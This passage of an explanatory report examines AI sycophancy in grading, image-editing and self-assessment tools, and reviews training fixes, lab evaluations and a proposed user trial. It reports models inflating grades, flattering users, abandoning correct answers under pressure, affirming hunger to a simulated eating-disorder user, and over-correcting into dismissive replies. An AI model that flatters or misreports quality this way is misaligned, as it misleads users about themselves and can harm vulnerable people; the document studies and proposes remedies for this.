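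Showing the original photo beside the edited one would make the changes obvious, but it would also lead users to compare their real face with a better-looking version, which self-discrepancy theory predicts will hurt. A written note such as "nose narrowed by 8%" might not avoid the problem, since advertising labels that named the altered body part seemed to make some women less satisfied with their bodies. A cautious developer could show the original only on request and test whether users who look at it become less happy with their face.

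### Writing tools

A developer can compare a tool's grades with a panel's by fitting a line through several hundred essays:

tool's grade = a + b × panel's grade

An accurate tool has a = 0 and b = 1. Grader A, the invented flatterer from the section on writing feedback, had a = 66 and b = 0.25. Subtracting 21 points from all its grades would correct its grade for an essay worth 60, but an essay worth 40 would still get 15 points too many and one worth 80 would get 15 too few. So the developer has to check the spread of the grades as well as their average.

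One model can grade the text without seeing the conversation, the user's name or any memory of earlier chats, so the claim "I wrote this" can't influence the grade. A second model can then explain the grade but not change it. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) cites experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which first-person phrasing made models more sycophantic, which also supports removing such cues. But hiding the author won't necessarily make the grades accurate. Most of the models in Sunkavalli's audit graded too harshly, even with no author to flatter. The method is also less useful for a personal statement, because the text itself describes the author.

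A rubric alone isn't enough, since the open models that Rangel and Davalos tested had one and still used too narrow a range of grades. Adding a sample essay at each grade would show the model what a 1 and a 6 look like. The samples should include good short essays and weak long ones, so that the model doesn't treat length as a sign of quality. The evidence for adding samples is indirect. It comes from the same study, which used human-scored essays to adjust several models' combined scores.

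Once the grade is fixed, the tool can word the criticism kindly. The developer can check the wording by showing other readers only the comments and asking what grade they would expect the essay to get. If they guess higher than the actual grade, the wording is too generous.

Kind wording looks fairly safe, because Cheng and colleagues found that a reply's warmth didn't change how much it influenced people's judgement. Training a model to be warm is riskier. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that this can make models less accurate and more sycophantic.

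### Self-assessment tools

A student who asks a chatbot how good she is at algebra could get a measurement instead of an opinion:

1. She predicts how many of 20 problems she will solve without help.
2. She answers each one and states the chance that her answer is right.
3. The tool marks her answers against a fixed key.
4. It shows her the prediction, the score and the difference.

If a user predicts she will solve 16 problems and solves 12, she has overestimated by 4. Luck alone could easily move her score by two problems in either direction, so the tool should show a margin of error and offer another test later.

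The tool can grade her stated chances with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

penalty = (stated chance − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose she is right on 60% of problems of a certain kind:

| Stated chance | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
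| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If a user's forecast of her own success is scored by squared error, she minimizes her average penalty by stating her true chance. When she states p and her true chance is q, the average penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The second term is the penalty for misjudging herself, and it is the same whether she understates or overstates her chance by 30 points.

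Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this kind of practice in *Training for Calibration* (1980). People rated their confidence in 200 answers per session and then received detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, nearly all of it after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over to only some other tasks. A student who learns to judge her algebra may still misjudge her essays. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, a bonus for accuracy didn't stop people from overestimating their scores, so rewards without feedback are probably not enough.

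No standard test exists for some questions, such as whether someone is a thoughtful partner. When a user asks one, a chatbot could decline to give a score, say that it has heard only one side, and suggest asking the partner. This design recommendation is also an inference.

### Making the model itself less sycophantic

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Bhalla and Gligorić tried "Do not be sycophantic" on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They measured how much a hint from the user changed the answer:

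S = log₁₀(share of yes answers after a hint of yes ÷ share after a hint of no)

A score of 0 means hints have no effect, and a score of 1 means the model says yes ten times as often after a hint of yes. The instruction lowered the score for some models and raised it for others. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which was when sycophancy was strongest.

A longer prompt with ten worked examples did better. In each example, a model considered what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's score when the user sounded certain fell from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, scored −0.37, meaning it said yes about 2.4 times as often to people who had hinted at no as to people who had hinted at yes. Some of the longer prompt's advantage may come from letting models reason before answering, since the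 short instruction allowed only a one-word reply.

Training can reduce sycophancy further than prompting can. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the training reward into five parts: resisting pressure, keeping to the supplied context, holding a consistent position, avoiding undue agreement and getting facts right. Sycophancy fell in all five models trained this way, and by up to 17 points on a test in which the user suggests an answer, a form of pressure absent from the training. None of the five parts directly concerns praise, so this method might not reduce inflated compliments.

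Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop preference training from amplifying it. In the invented essay example, where flattery earned a bonus of 0.4, a matching penalty would keep flattering replies at 20% instead of the 93% they would otherwise reach. The penalty wouldn't remove the original 20%, which matters because Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was present before preference training began.

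*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did drop answers. That further training includes imitating example answers, so developers should probably check those examples for flattery as well as changing the reward.

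Another approach is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) trained models on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. Compared with ordinary preference training, this lowered users' immediate satisfaction but raised their later ratings. It also made the models' recommendations more useful in practice and reduced users' regret about their choices. OpenAI said after its April 2025 update that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

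A writing tool could ask students to rate its comments after a teacher has marked the final draft. But delaying the rating helps only if users learn in the meantime how accurate the feedback was. Someone who never finds out that a chatbot overrated their intelligence may like the estimate just as much a month later.

### How laboratories measure flattery

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 simulated sessions for each model tested. One AI model plays the user and sets up the situation, and another scores the replies on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

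This method is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how often a model inflates an essay's grade. It scores every session for sycophancy, including many in which there is little to praise. It also combines praise and agreement into one score, so a model could agree less and flatter more without its score changing. The judge was Mythos 5, another Claude model, which might share some of Mythos 5.1's blind spots.

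OpenAI has measured sycophancy both in prepared tests and in live use. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a benchmark-tracking site, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary results from live use, with sycophancy down 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These reductions are large, but they don't show whether users' opinions of themselves became more accurate.

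Outside audits can use finer scales than pass-or-fail tests, which could easily miss a tool that adds half a grade to every essay. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 replies from eight versions of Google's Gemini on separate five-point scales for sycophancy and truthfulness.

To show how a model grades essays, a laboratory could publish the model's average signed error against a panel's marks and the change in grade when the user says "I wrote this".

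### Coldness and needless disagreement

Reducing flattery may make a model less pleasant. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in mid-2026, people inside the company found it less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but cooler in personal conversations. Dismissive "wet blanket" replies were also slightly more common. Mythos 5.1 likewise scored worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and wet-blanket replies. Many things changed between these models, so the comparisons don't prove that reducing flattery caused the coldness.

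A model can also become too resistant to correction. If a student correctly points out that the tool has misread her thesis, it should change the grade. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy also made models correct fewer of their real mistakes when they had too little room to finish reasoning, but not when they had enough. Developers should therefore report both how often a model corrects itself after a valid objection and how often it gives in to an invalid one.

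Giving chatbots a neutral tone and making them disagree with users both look like weak fixes. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a neutral tone didn't remove the effects of sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues' participants disliked disagreeable chatbots and judged them biased, so users may ignore such a chatbot's criticism even when it is accurate.

### User choice and protection

Many people choose flattery. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs in random order. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

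*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found many complaints that ChatGPT's compliments wasted time and made it less credible. Only about 0.26% of users raised the concern that the compliments could inflate people's opinions of themselves. That small share isn't very reassuring, because people who believe a false compliment have no reason to complain about it.

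A reasonable compromise is to let adults choose a tool's tone but not the grade it gives. Someone who wants only encouragement could switch grading off, and someone who wants a slimmer jaw could request that edit. This respects people's taste without giving them false information. The compromise is an inference, and it may not work if users take a warm tone to mean a high grade.

Minors need stricter defaults because they have less experience judging such tools, and their academic skills and body image are still developing. OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for under-18s with its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model to handle eating disorders and body-image risks more carefully for users known or predicted to be under 18. The six categories in its under-18 tests include eating disorders and emotional reliance, but not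 inflated grades or praise. A sensible default for minors would be to turn off facial reshaping and scores for attractiveness or intelligence. Schools could still use graded feedback that a teacher has checked.

Tools shouldn't try to protect people with low self-esteem by praising them more. In an experiment by Brummelman and colleagues, lavish praise led children with low self-esteem to avoid hard tasks. Agreeing with users can also make a harmful self-view worse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT supplied affirmations about hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

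Quietly raising the grades of users who seem to have low self-esteem would be a mistake, because those users could no longer trust any good grade. A better option is to let everyone read the comments and a suggested next step before deciding whether to see the score. Predict-then-test tools also carry a risk for people with low self-esteem, since a low score may confirm their worst fears, but those who underrate themselves would get good news they had reason to believe.

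### A test that a developer could run

The three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is a good model for a developer's test. It randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and gave all the AI versions the same instructions on tone. Participants with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day. People who used the sycophantic version didn't rate themselves significantly higher, relative to the average person, than those who used the neutral version (0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.26). Rathje and colleagues had found such an increase after one political conversation, so the effect may depend on the topic or fade with time.

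The developer of a writing assistant could adapt this design by randomly assigning adult volunteers to four groups:

- the current assistant;
- accurate grades, with comments in the current assistant's tone;
- the same accurate grades, with comments in a plain tone;
- no AI feedback until the study ends.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of accuracy, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of tone. Everyone would write one text without help at the start, another after three weeks and a third after eight. In between, the first three groups would use their assigned assistant on six pieces of writing. Participants would predict the grade of each unaided text before seeing any result for it. A panel would then grade the texts without knowing who wrote them, when they were written, or which group the writer was in.

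The main outcome would be the size of the gap between predicted and actual grades at week eight. The direction of the gap would show whether people had become too confident or too harsh on themselves. The developer should also measure the quality of people's unaided writing, how much they revised, their mood, and whether they were still writing. The measures need to be specific. In *Tailored to you* (2026), five sessions with a personalised chatbot didn't change people's general belief in their own abilities, but such a broad measure could miss a change in what they think of their essays.

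The follow-up at week eight matters because some effects appear late. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial of giving up AI, found no significant differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy when the trial ended, but differences had emerged two weeks later.

Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups would take about 400 people in each, or 1,600 across all four. To allow for a quarter of them dropping out, the developer should recruit about 2,100. It should also try to survey people who stop using the assistant, because otherwise a harsh version that drove away its most discouraged users would look better than it was. The plan should include a separate analysis of people who started with low self-esteem, with extra recruits from that group if necessary.

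The same design would work for the other tools with different outcome measures. Users of an image editor could try to pick their real face out of a line-up of blended versions, as in Epley and Whitchurch's study, and rate their looks some time after the editor is turned off. Users of a self-assessment tool could predict their score on a new test.

Before testing begins, the developer should publish its criteria for releasing the accurate version. For example, it could require better predictions at week eight, unaided writing that is no worse, and no extra dropout among people with low self-esteem. Immediate user ratings shouldn't decide the release, since users also liked the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.
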